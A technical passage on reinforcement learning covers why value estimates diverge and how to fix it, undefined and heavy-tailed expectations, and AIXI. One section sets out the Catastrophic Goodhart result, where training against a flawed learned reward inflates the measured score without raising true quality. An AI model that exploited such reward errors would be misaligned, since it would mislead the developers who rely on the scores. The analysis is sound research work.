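| Cap the target at 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scale each state's features to length 1 | 9.0 | 3.7 |

Clipping rewards makes no difference because every reward is already zero, and a second critic doesn't help if both critics' estimates are too high. The cap stops the estimate from growing, but leaves it at the wrong number. Only the last remedy, scaling each state's features to length 1, moves the estimate towards zero. The features are the numbers that the critic multiplies by its weights, here 1 for the first state and 2 for the second. Once both have length 1, an update no longer raises the target faster than the estimate. With a single feature,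 this scaling also gives the two states the same estimate, but a network with hundreds of features can still give them different ones.

### Target networks and paired critics

The most common remedy keeps two versions of the critic. The online network trains as usual, while a delayed copy, the target network, computes the targets. The deep Q-network overwrites the copy at fixed intervals. Other systems move it slightly at every update:

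new copy = τ · (online network) + (1 − τ) · (old copy),

where τ is a small number such as 0.005.

While the copy stays fixed, fitting the critic is an ordinary regression problem. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for critics that store a separate number for each state and action. If the largest error is E at the start of one such period, the expected error at the start of the next is at most γE plus the error left by the regression. A rough regression is good enough early on, when E is large, but later the regression has to be more accurate, so the periods should get longer. The best rate of increase is a factor of γ^(−2/3) per period, which for γ = 0.99 means doubling the length about every 103 periods.

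That argument holds only if the error shrinks in each period. In the two-state example, the estimate instead settles at 1.98 times its previous value, and the next refresh makes this the starting point. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a target network only slows the divergence here. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* concludes more generally that target networks make the updates steadier without changing where they end up.

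*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves that several divergent methods converge when a target network and a ridge penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero, are added. The proofs cover value estimates that are linear in their weights. The penalty also shifts the weights away from their correct values. If the correct value of a single weight is 1, and the penalty counts as much as the squared error, the weight settles at 1/2.

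In practice, target networks work better than these examples suggest. In van Hasselt and colleagues' Atari runs, the versions that used them had the fewest impossible estimates. But the targets they provide are out of date. *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020) found that target networks made Q-learning worse on the paper's test tasks. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, keep the delayed copy but train on the transitions where its targets agree best with the online network's. On ten Atari games, this raised the median peak score by 38% and added less than 4% to the training time.

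Engineers add a second critic to reduce overestimation. In double Q-learning, one network picks the best next action and another evaluates it, so the same error is less likely to affect both steps. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this cut overestimation by a factor of 3 to 5 on 49 Atari games. A more conservative version evaluates each action with two critics and uses the smaller estimate in the target.

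In the earlier example, two actions are worthless, but a critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The higher of a single critic's two estimates averages 0.5. With two independent critics, the smaller estimate for an action is 1 only if both critics are too high, which has probability 1/4. The higher of the two actions' smaller estimates averages −0.125. If every state is like this and γ = 0.99, bootstrapping settles at about −12, instead of 49.5 with one critic.

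The remaining error is much smaller, but it is now an underestimate, and it grows when the critics disagree more. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports that disturbances from an adversary during training can turn this disagreement into lasting underestimation, and adds a penalty for disagreement. Underestimates are usually safer than overestimates because the agent doesn't seek out actions it undervalues, but it may therefore never try a good one.

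### Normalising the network

*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that train many times on each new piece of experience. This makes better use of scarce data, but such agents often stop learning. Earlier researchers had blamed this on overfitting to the first experiences.

Hussing and colleagues collected 1,000 random samples from a simulated task, trained an agent on them for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates, and then let it continue normally. More initial training led to larger value estimates and slower learning afterwards. The estimates were far too high even for recorded actions, which counts against simple overfitting, since an overfitted critic should at least be accurate on its own training data. Using the smaller of two critics' estimates, as the agents already did, wasn't enough to prevent the divergence. Keeping the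 agent's choices close to recorded actions reduced it, which suggests that unfamiliar actions helped to start it.

Their remedy divides each feature vector by its length, so every vector has length 1. Both (3, 4) and (300, 400) become (0.6, 0.8). The estimate is a weighted sum of these features, so it can't exceed the length of the final layer's weight vector. The critic can still learn large values, but only by enlarging those final weights. With this change, the agent started learning immediately even after 100,000 initial updates, and its estimates were about the right size.

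Agents with the projection were also tested on 15 simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds each. With 8 updates per step, they matched the average performance of ordinary agents that used 32 updates per step and periodic resets. A reset discards the learned weights and retrains the network on stored experience. This removes a bad estimate whatever its cause, but it works only if the agent found something useful before the reset. On difficult tasks with a simulated dog, ordinary agents with resets did no better than a random policy, while agents with the projection learned well even with one update per step.

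There were other problems besides divergence. Performance fell slightly when the projected agents went from 8 updates per step to 32, and resetting the part of the network that chooses actions recovered much of the loss. On a hopping task, one critic worked better than two, apparently because the pair's value estimates were too low, but a single critic was unstable in some other environments.

Layer normalisation is a milder way of controlling the features. It subtracts the average of a layer's signals and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Therefore, an extreme action can't produce an extreme estimate just by making the signals larger.

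Gallici, Fellows and colleagues proved in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) that layer normalisation and a small penalty on the weights can make temporal-difference learning converge without a target network, even on off-policy data. Instability from the network's nonlinearity shrinks as the normalised layer gets wider. Off-policy data still causes some instability even with a wide layer, but normalisation limits it however the data were collected, and the penalty cancels what remains. The result requires bounded weights and a sufficiently wide layer, and it doesn't guarantee that the critic converges to the true values.

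In Baird's example, where ordinary training diverges, most of the stabilising effect came from normalisation, and the penalty made little difference by itself. Gallici and colleagues then built PQN, a version of Q-learning with no target network and no large store of past experience. It collects data from many copies of the environment at once. On the 57 standard Atari games, PQN matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complicated descendant of the deep Q-network, in a small fraction of the training time, and it reached human-level scores on 40 games.

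This is strong evidence that a target network isn't essential, but normalisation isn't the only reason PQN works without one. PQN also replaces part of each bootstrapped target with rewards the agent actually received. Its performance dropped significantly without this, and it also dropped without layer normalisation.

Researchers still disagree about why normalisation works. Yue and colleagues found that it kept their measure of self-excitation low, while two other standard ways of restraining a network, weight decay and dropout, did not. In *How Does Layer Normalization Improve Deep Q-learning?*, Snyder, Daneshmand and Wei found that layer normalisation was among the most effective kinds of normalisation on four offline control tasks. They study several possible reasons for its effectiveness, including less interference between states and a gradual fall in the effective learning rate.

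That fall happens because doubling the weights before a normalised layer leaves its output almost unchanged, so as the weights grow, a step of the same size has less effect. *Normalization and Effective Learning Rates in Reinforcement Learning* warns that this can nearly stop learning too soon. Normalisation can also hurt performance in other ways. On one walking task, Bu and colleagues found that it prevented runaway estimates but left the agent with about a third of the usual return.

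Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that deeper versions of PQN collapsed despite layer normalisation. The training signals that adjust the early layers had almost disappeared. Direct connections from the image-processing layers to every later layer, and an optimiser that accounts for the curvature of the error, restored these signals. The combination beat ordinary PQN on 90% of the 57 Atari games, with a median improvement of 83% over three seeds. These changes do not alter the agent's goal, but the evidence mostly concerns networks that stop adapting rather than values that grow without limit.

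### Bounding rewards and values

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network and trained it with every positive reward set to 1 and every negative reward set to −1. Maximum Atari scores range from 10 in one game to 89 million in another, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Clipping the rewards this way let the same learning rate work across games, but the 2013 paper warned that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

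Suppose one strategy earns 100 points once and another earns 10 points three times. Their totals are 100 and 30, but with each reward clipped to 1 they become 1 and 3, so the agent learns the worse strategy. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives a real example from Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points but counts as 1. When most rewards are larger than 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores rather than its total score.

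Clipping rewards often works on Atari because, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes, many of the games suit an agent that collects frequent rewards. But clipping changes the goal and doesn't reliably fix the estimates. In the Atari runs with impossible value estimates, the rewards were already clipped, which limited the true values but not the critic's estimates.

Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) proposed rescaling the targets instead. Their method, Pop-Art, tracks the average and spread of recent targets and trains the network on the rescaled numbers. Whenever the scale changes, Pop-Art adjusts the final layer so that the critic's actual estimates stay the same. For example, if the scale rises from 1 to 100, it divides the final weights by 100. Pop-Art made clipping unnecessary without reducing overall performance. Rescaling leaves the agent's goal unchanged, but a critic could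 still diverge because the scale would grow along with its targets.

Another method shrinks large values but keeps them distinct. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a function that, apart from a small extra term, turns a positive value z into √(z + 1) − 1. A value of 10 becomes 2.3 and a value of 100 becomes 9.0. In games without chance, the function preserves the ranking of actions.

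When outcomes are uncertain, squashing can change how the agent ranks its options. An even chance of 0 or 100 is worth 50 on average, but its squashed value averages 4.5. A guaranteed 40 has a squashed value of 5.4, so the agent prefers it. Squashing has made the agent averse to risk, much as a ceiling on utility would.

Engineers can also bound the values. With clipped rewards and γ = 0.99, every true value lies within ±100, so capping the targets there doesn't exclude any of them. But the cap only limits the error and doesn't correct it. In the two-state example, the first state's estimate stays at 100 forever. If the estimates for several actions reach the cap, the agent also can't tell from them which action is best.

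A categorical critic keeps its value estimates within a fixed range. It predicts the probability of each return on a fixed list, such as −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100, rather than a single number. Its value estimate is the probability-weighted average of those returns, so it can't leave that range. *QF3* (2026) lists critics that predict distributions among the recent methods that keep large-scale Q-learning stable.

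A bounded critic may still learn poorly. Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, improved an agent with a categorical critic to roughly Rainbow's level on Atari without changing the training objective. They did this by limiting how sharply a single layer's output could change with its input.

If true returns can fall outside the range, changing the range can change what the agent prefers. With a ceiling of 100, the agent values a sure return of 150 and a sure return of 1,000 equally. The ceiling then works like the philosophers' cap on payoffs.

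### Distrusting unfamiliar actions

In offline learning, where the agent can't test the actions it overrates, conservative Q-learning lowers the estimates for actions that the learned policy chooses more often than the data do. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the extra penalty as

α · (average Q for the policy's actions − average Q for recorded actions),

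where α sets its strength. For a critic that stores a separate number for each state and action, one can show that adding this to half the squared error lowers each estimate below its target by

α · (policy's probability / data's probability − 1).

Suppose 1% of the movements in a robot's dataset are violent and 99% are gentle, while the learned policy would choose each kind half the time. With α = 1, the penalty lowers the value estimate for violent movements by 49 and raises the estimate for gentle ones by about 0.5. The policy then shifts towards gentle movements, which reduces the penalty.

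This protects the agent from inflated estimates, but it can also keep it from choosing a better action. The penalty depends on the proportions in the data, not on the amount of evidence. Even if that 1% included a million successful violent movements, the formula would lower their value by the same 49. So besides maximising its expected return, the agent also favours whatever the people or machines that produced the dataset tended to do.

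Kim and Oh try to reduce this pessimism by using longer stretches of recorded experience. Without sampling error or a penalty, their critic converges to the value of a policy that follows the data with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. With λ = 0.7, the agent evaluates actions as if it would follow the data at 70% of later steps. This keeps the estimates closer to recorded behaviour, so a milder penalty is enough.

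The mixed policy provably performs at least as well as the one that produced the data, apart from sampling error. In reported tests on a standard set of offline tasks, the method consistently beat earlier single-step methods and was less sensitive to α than ordinary conservative Q-learning. The improvement comes from estimating the value of a partly imitative policy instead of the best policy. This could be a serious drawback when the data is poor, but the added reliability may justify it when the data is good.

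Rewarding the agent for imitating recorded actions works similarly. Yue and colleagues found that this reduced self-excitation but introduced a substantial bias, whereas layer normalisation kept values stable without that bias. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a critic that predicts a distribution of returns, gives less weight to unreliable training examples, and derives pessimistic values from the distribution. This targets the critic's uncertainty more directly, but a pessimistic agent may also avoid outcomes that are merely variable.

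### Removing an ingredient

Another approach is to rely less on one part of the deadly triad, such as bootstrapping. An agent can do this by adding up several real rewards before it uses the critic's estimate. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared targets with 1, 3 and 10 real rewards on Atari, and impossible values became less common as the number grew. Adding rewards doesn't change what the critic is learning to estimate if the data come from the current policy, but in older data the extra rewards partly reflect what an earlier policy did.

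Agents can avoid training on old data by learning on-policy. They collect experience with the current policy, train on it and then discard it, so they don't need a replay buffer, the store of past transitions that the deep Q-network uses. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) works largely this way and also discourages large changes to the policy in a single round. On-policy learning usually requires more fresh experience, which is harder to collect with a real robot than in a simulator.

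On-policy learning isn't guaranteed to be stable either. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the agent's current estimates determine what data it collects next, so a bad estimate can lead to bad training data. Removing the replay buffer also doesn't always make learning on-policy. PQN has no large buffer, but it is still off-policy because it explores with partly random actions while it learns the value of choosing the best ones.

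Engineers can also keep all three ingredients and change the update. Baird proposed adjusting both the estimate and its target to reduce the squared gap between them, instead of treating the target as fixed. In the two-state example the gap is 0.98w, so with a step size of 0.1 each update multiplies w by about 0.904, and the estimate shrinks toward zero. But when outcomes are random, part of the squared gap comes from chance rather than error, so minimising the gap can give wrong values. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* favours a version that corrects for this.

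Some language-model training removes the critic altogether. In group relative policy optimisation, which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a scoring program or another model grades them. Training then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Each answer's advantage is

(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation.

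If one of four answers is correct and scores 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. No learned estimate is used to compute its own target, so the kind of divergence in the two-state example can't happen.

Subtracting the average doesn't change the goal, because it only compares each answer with what the model usually achieves on that prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt matters. With large groups, the standard deviation is 0.5 if the model succeeds half the time and about 0.1 if it succeeds 1% of the time, so the same increase in the success rate counts about five times as much on the harder prompt. Trainers can leave out the division if they don't want this.

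The method has practical limits too. If every answer to a prompt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. A single score for a whole answer also doesn't identify which step made it good or bad. And the agent must be able to try the same situation several times, which is easy with a written prompt but often impossible for a robot, because it can't undo actions such as dropping a glass.

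## Learning problems whose true value is infinite or undefined

The remedies for a diverging critic all assume there is a true value for the critic to approach. When a learning problem has no such value, the designer has to choose a different target.

### Endless tasks without discounting

Many tasks have no natural end, such as managing a warehouse's stock. Without discounting, a policy that earns 1 per step has an infinite expected return, and so does a policy that earns 2. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, therefore take the average reward per step as the real goal in such tasks, and treat the discount factor as a setting of the learning method. If r is the average reward, the differential value of a state s is

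h(s) = expected sum of (reward − r) over all steps after starting in s.

Suppose a machine earns 3 per step while it works and nothing while it is broken. After each step, a working machine breaks with probability 1/4, and a broken one returns to work with probability 1/2. In the long run it works two thirds of the time, so r = 2. The expected rewards depend on how it starts:

| Step | Starts working | Starts broken | Difference |
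|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.06 | 1.88 | 0.19 |
| Total over all steps | infinite | infinite | 4 |

Subtracting 2 from each expected reward and summing gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 for the working machine and −2 − 1/2 − 1/8 − … = −8/3 for the broken one. These differential values differ by 4, so a one-off instant repair is worth up to 4, even though both totals are infinite.

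Differential value subtracts the same average reward from the reward at every time step before summing. Relative expectation similarly ranks Petrograd above St Petersburg by subtracting one game's payoff from the other's in each state before summing. Nover and Hájek's objection about the dropped cards has less force in learning problems, because the rewards arrive in a definite order.

Even so, the sum of differences may not converge. In an example from Naik and colleagues, an agent cycles through three states and earns a reward of 3 once per cycle, so the average reward per step, r, is 1. Starting just before the reward, the running totals of reward minus average are 2, 1, 0, repeating forever. The usual remedy is to average the running totals, which gives this starting state a differential value of 1.

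### Comparing policies with the same average

The average reward is not affected by anything that happens only finitely often. A policy that loses a million units of reward on its first step and then behaves perfectly has the same average as one that behaves perfectly throughout. *Evaluating the Infinite* compares the average to a dark camera filter, which makes a very bright scene visible but hides detail in the shadows.

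A finer test is overtaking, under which one policy beats another if its running total of expected reward eventually stays ahead. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, gives a simple case where neither policy overtakes the other. One choice leads to the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other leads to a single reward c followed by the same stream, one step late:

- First choice: 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …
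- Second choice: c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

The first choice's lead alternates between 2 − c and −c forever, so neither choice stays ahead if c is between 0 and 2. Average overtaking instead uses the lead's long-run average. This is 1 − c, because a one-step delay loses exactly one step's average reward, which is 1. The first choice is therefore better if c is below 1.

Blackwell optimality gives nearly the same result through discounting. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is the best policy for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. With a discount factor γ, the first choice leads by 2/(1 + γ) − c. If c = 1.25, the second choice is better for every γ above 0.6, so it is Blackwell-optimal. If c = 1, the two choices tie under average overtaking, but the first is Blackwell-optimal because it leads at every γ below 1.

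David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. In these problems, a fixed policy produces expected rewards that approach a repeating cycle, and streams like this are much easier to rank than infinite reward streams in general. *Evaluating the Infinite* reports that no one can write out a complete ranking of all infinite reward streams that counts every improvement and ignores swaps between two times. Jonsson proves that if a ranking counts every improvement, ignores such swaps and meets three further conditions, any fixed policy it ranks best among fixed policies is also best by average overtaking.

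With infinitely many situations, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a task in which the agent can stop at any step t and collect a one-time reward of 1 − 1/t. The agent should stop eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. Discounting would create a best stopping time, but the discount factor γ alone would determine it. With γ = 0.99, stopping at step 10 or step 11 is best, and a larger γ would make the best step later.

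Learning a Blackwell-optimal policy from experience is harder than proving that one exists. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) cites a result that, in tasks with deterministic transitions, such a policy can be learned only if, among other conditions, a single policy is best by the finer comparison. This makes sense because in a near-tie like the one at c = 1, a tiny error in the estimated rewards can reverse the ranking.

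### Subtracting the average in training

Average reward is also useful to agents that do discount. A state's discounted value is

r/(1 − γ) + h(s) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

In the machine example with γ = 0.999, the first term is 2,000. The working machine is worth about 2,001.3 and the broken one about 1,997.3. The critic has to learn the 2,000 separately for each state, and an error of 1% would hide the difference of 4 that matters for choosing an action. Reward centering subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward, so the critic only has to learn the small remainder of each value.

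Naik and colleagues tested this with Q-learning on a task of admitting jobs to a set of servers. At γ = 0.999, the learned values for states the agent visited were about 1,434 without centering and 0.5 with it. Centering also prevented the drop in performance that otherwise occurred as γ approached 1.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, ran larger tests on simulated robots and Atari games. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies in an endless task, but it ruined the performance of almost every ordinary agent on the robot tasks. Centering eliminated this problem but only reduced the harm from a large discount factor, so the result from the smaller tasks didn't fully carry over. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) also found that a centered agent was less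 sensitive to the discount factor.

For soft actor-critic, a common method for controlling robots, Wan and colleagues report that centering improved performance by a mean of 158% over 15 robot tasks. Most of that comes from a single swimming task, which improved by 2,273%. The mean over the other 14 is about 7%. Centering rarely hurt, but it typically helped only modestly when the settings were well chosen.

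The average reward is hard to estimate when the data come from another policy, because a running mean of the rewards measures that policy's average. An estimate that is wrong by k shifts every discounted value by k/(1 − γ). Naik and colleagues instead adjust the average using the critic's errors, which works better but lets the critic's mistakes affect the average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) found that the exact form of this adjustment affects stability in deep networks, since the average also enters the critic's targets.

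Without discounting, the learned values aren't unique either. In the machine example, adding 10 to both differential values doesn't change the equations the critic is trained to satisfy. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) notes that separate runs can therefore reach different values, and adds a constraint to prevent this. The ambiguity doesn't affect the choice of actions as long as the differences in value between states are right.

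Centering isn't safe for tasks that end. Suppose an agent in a maze gets −1 per step until it reaches the exit. The average reward is −1, and subtracting it makes every reward zero, so the agent no longer has any reason to leave.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

The average reward of even a single step can be hard to learn. Researchers usually study this in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoff distributions. Its regret is the expected amount it loses by not always choosing the option with the highest mean.

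Suppose an option pays 100,000 with a probability of one in 10 billion, and otherwise nothing. Its mean is 0.00001. An agent that plays it 10,000 times has a one-in-a-million chance of seeing the prize, and if the prize appears once, the sample mean is 10. An agent that needs to be right with very high confidence therefore has to allow for an enormous error in its estimate.

Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, analyse estimators that do much better:

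- **Truncated mean.** Payoffs above a cut-off count as zero. The cut-off rises as data accumulate, so the estimate still approaches the true mean.
- **Median of means.** The agent divides the payoffs into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages.

For the option above, their guarantee for the truncated mean keeps the error below about 0.15 at the same level of confidence, with a cut-off of about 27 by the 10,000th play. The median of means uses the median of the group averages as its estimate. For example, the groups (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 900) and (3, 2, 1) have averages of 2, 301 and 2, so the estimate is 2, while the plain average of all nine payoffs is about 102.

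When an agent uses the truncated mean, adding a constant to every payoff can change which option it chooses. The same weakness led Easwaran to require stable principal values. The median of means avoids it.

The guarantees assume that the average of |payoff|^(1+ε) is finite for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε = 1, the variance is finite, and regret grows no faster in order than it would with bounded payoffs. For smaller ε, the bound contains the factor

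(1/gap)^(1/ε) · ln n,

where n is the number of plays and the gap is the difference between the best option's mean and another's. With a gap of 0.1, the first part is 10 if ε = 1, 100 if ε = 1/2 and 10 billion if ε = 0.1. Bubeck and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this dependence on the gap in general. St Petersburg and Pasadena fall outside the theory altogether, because even the average size of their payoffs is infinite.

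The same difficulty arises in tasks with many steps. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) considers a standard method that favours options whose value might still be high. If the method uses the plain sample mean, it eventually explores at random, because staying reliable over a long run requires an ever higher confidence level, which widens the margin of error faster than new data can narrow it.

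### Rewards without a mean

These estimators help a great deal, but only if there is a mean to estimate. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards made up of a fixed number plus symmetric noise, which may be as heavy-tailed as the Agnesi game or heavier. Each option's fixed number is the centre of its reward distribution, and the agent tries to choose the option with the highest one.

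Their estimator reverses the order of the median of means, taking the median of each group and then averaging the medians. A median is near the centre if enough of the payoffs are, however extreme the others are. By their bound, the median of 100 Agnesi plays has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being more than 4 away from zero. For the average of 100 plays, the chance is about 16%, the same as for a single play.

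This gives the Agnesi game a value of zero, which matches its principal value. But the match depends on symmetry, and Zhong and colleagues say the problem wouldn't be well defined without it. The Pasadena game's payoffs have no centre of symmetry. Their median is 2, well above ln 2, and the St Petersburg game's median is anywhere from 2 to 4. An agent could learn to maximise the median, but that is a different goal, and it ignores the size of any loss with a probability below 1/2. The median is easy to estimate, but that is not much of a reason to adopt the goal of maximising it.

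### Errors in a learned reward

Heavy tails can also come from mistakes in the reward. Developers often train language models on a learned reward, a second model's prediction of how people would rate an answer. Because those predictions are imperfect, training usually subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model. If the original policy Q gives an answer x the probability Q(x) and the trained policy P gives it P(x), the penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence:

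KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, and such a distribution can still have a finite mean. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

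The construction makes very rare, very overrated answers slightly more likely. Suppose that under the original policy, the error in the measured reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The new policy raises that probability to 10/t and otherwise keeps relative probabilities the same. Expected measured reward then rises by at least 10. The last column shows the divergence for the same change if the original probability were e^(−t), a light tail.

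| Cut-off t | New chance of exceeding t | KL, tail 1/t³ | KL, tail e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in measured reward requires almost no KL divergence from the original model. If t is a billion, a gain of 1,000 requires a divergence of only about 0.00005. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum for any β, although each of these policies has a finite expected reward. If true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the original can't have a much higher true value, so in the limit measured reward grows without bound while true value gets no better than the original model's.

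The theorem guarantees that such policies exist but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, possibly with real improvement. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes true value grow without limit.

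Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models with random and model-written answers, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for answers that one of the models greatly overrates. Using the best answer they found 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised average reward by less than 0.03, the opposite of the dangerous pattern. This is reassuring about those models, but they were small, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible answers. Light tails also don't guarantee that optimisation is safe. Earlier experiments had found that heavily optimising a learned reward lowers true quality, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on true value.

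A bounded reward rules out the unlimited case, since no error can exceed the bound. But if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as trading profits often are, a bound makes the agent indifferent to the largest gains and losses. Another option is to base the penalty on the average of (P(x)/Q(x) − 1)² under the original policy. The gain in measured reward is then at most the reward's standard deviation times the square root of that average, and the divergence in the second row of the table would be about a million instead of 0.02. This limit on the gain requires the reward to have finite variance, the same condition under which bandit learning works well.

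### Beliefs that stop predicting

An agent's expected value can also be undefined because its beliefs don't cover every future. Wyeth and Hutter study this for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. Like the agents in de Blanc's result, AIXI gives some weight to every environment that a program could simulate, and chooses the actions with the highest expected return.

Some of these programs produce a finite history and then run forever without producing anything more. No algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI can't exclude them. As a result, the probabilities it gives to the possible next observations may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, the remaining 0.1 belongs to no continuation at all, and more computing power wouldn't assign it to one. There are several ways to value that gap:

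- **Death.** The history ends there, and the agent gets no further reward.
- **Renormalising.** The agent ignores hypotheses that have stopped predicting and scales up the rest.
- **Caution.** The agent considers every way of spreading the missing probability over possible continuations, and uses the lowest resulting expected value. The Choquet integral, an extension of the ordinary average to probabilities that don't add up, gives this number.

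Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the problem with an agent that chooses between a safe and a risky action at every step. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 on the first step, 1/4 on the second, and so on. An agent that always takes the safe action gets a total of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, however stopped predictions are treated.

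The value of always taking the risk depends on how the agent treats the gap. Under death, the agent receives the first reward with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and so on, so the value is 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. Renormalising removes the danger, so the value is 2. Under caution, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step, the minimum in this environment, and the value is 4/3.

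| Treatment | Always safe | Always risky | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | safe |
| Caution | 1 | 4/3 | risky |
| Renormalising | 1 | 2 | risky |

If zero were the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation would give zero reward, so assuming the worst would produce the same value as treating the gap as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove this in general, which explains why the standard formula for AIXI's value, usually interpreted as treating the gap as death, can also be interpreted as assuming the worst.

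The treatments also give different results when rewards can be negative. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes the safe action's reward −2 and the risky one's −1. Under the death treatment, playing safe is then worth −2 and taking the risk −1/3, so the agent switches to the risky policy, partly because death prevents further losses. Earlier work by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter found that agents with only negative rewards can be suicidal. Caution and renormalising lower both policies' values by 3 and keep their order. The death treatment therefore depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which is reasonable only if zero represents the value of being dead.

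Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an agent's chance of dying. When a program stops making predictions, that may only be a defect in the hypothesis. Renormalising fits that view better, but there is no standard way to do it, and in this example it makes the agent ignore the danger entirely. Caution has a technical advantage, because under suitable conditions a program can approximate the value ever more closely from below. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a principled way to renormalise instead.

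## Which rules a trained system could follow

A critic always outputs a finite number. After training on a thousand plays of the Agnesi game, it might estimate the value at 1.7, which is indistinguishable from its estimate for a game that always pays 1.7. A trained agent will therefore pick the action with the larger estimate even when an expectation is undefined, unless its designers build something to detect this.

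The closest existing method trains models to detect missing information. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained six small language models to recognise when they couldn't justify a decision. In one problem, the model must decide whether to offer academic support to a struggling student. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the chance of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. In some problems, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text of the same length, and the model had to name what was missing and make no decision. For five of the six models, the most accurate system used one trained model to pass only complete problems to a second model trained to decide.

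A similar gate might sort gambles into those with finite, infinite and undefined expectations, but this looks harder. The description of the Pasadena game is complete, so the gate would have to detect that the gains and the losses both have infinite sums. Even if the gate sorted the gambles correctly, the agent would still need a rule for choosing between them, and each rule requires different information.

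### Shared draws and separate draws

Relative expectation requires both options' payoffs in the same state. A simulator can provide them by running each option with the same random draws. The table compares five plays of St Petersburg with plays of Petrograd that use the same coin flips and with plays that use separate flips.

| Play | St Petersburg | Petrograd, same coin | Difference | Petrograd, own coin | Difference | Average difference so far, own coin |
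|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 3 | −5 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 17 | 13 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 33 | 1 | 3 | −29 | −3.4 |

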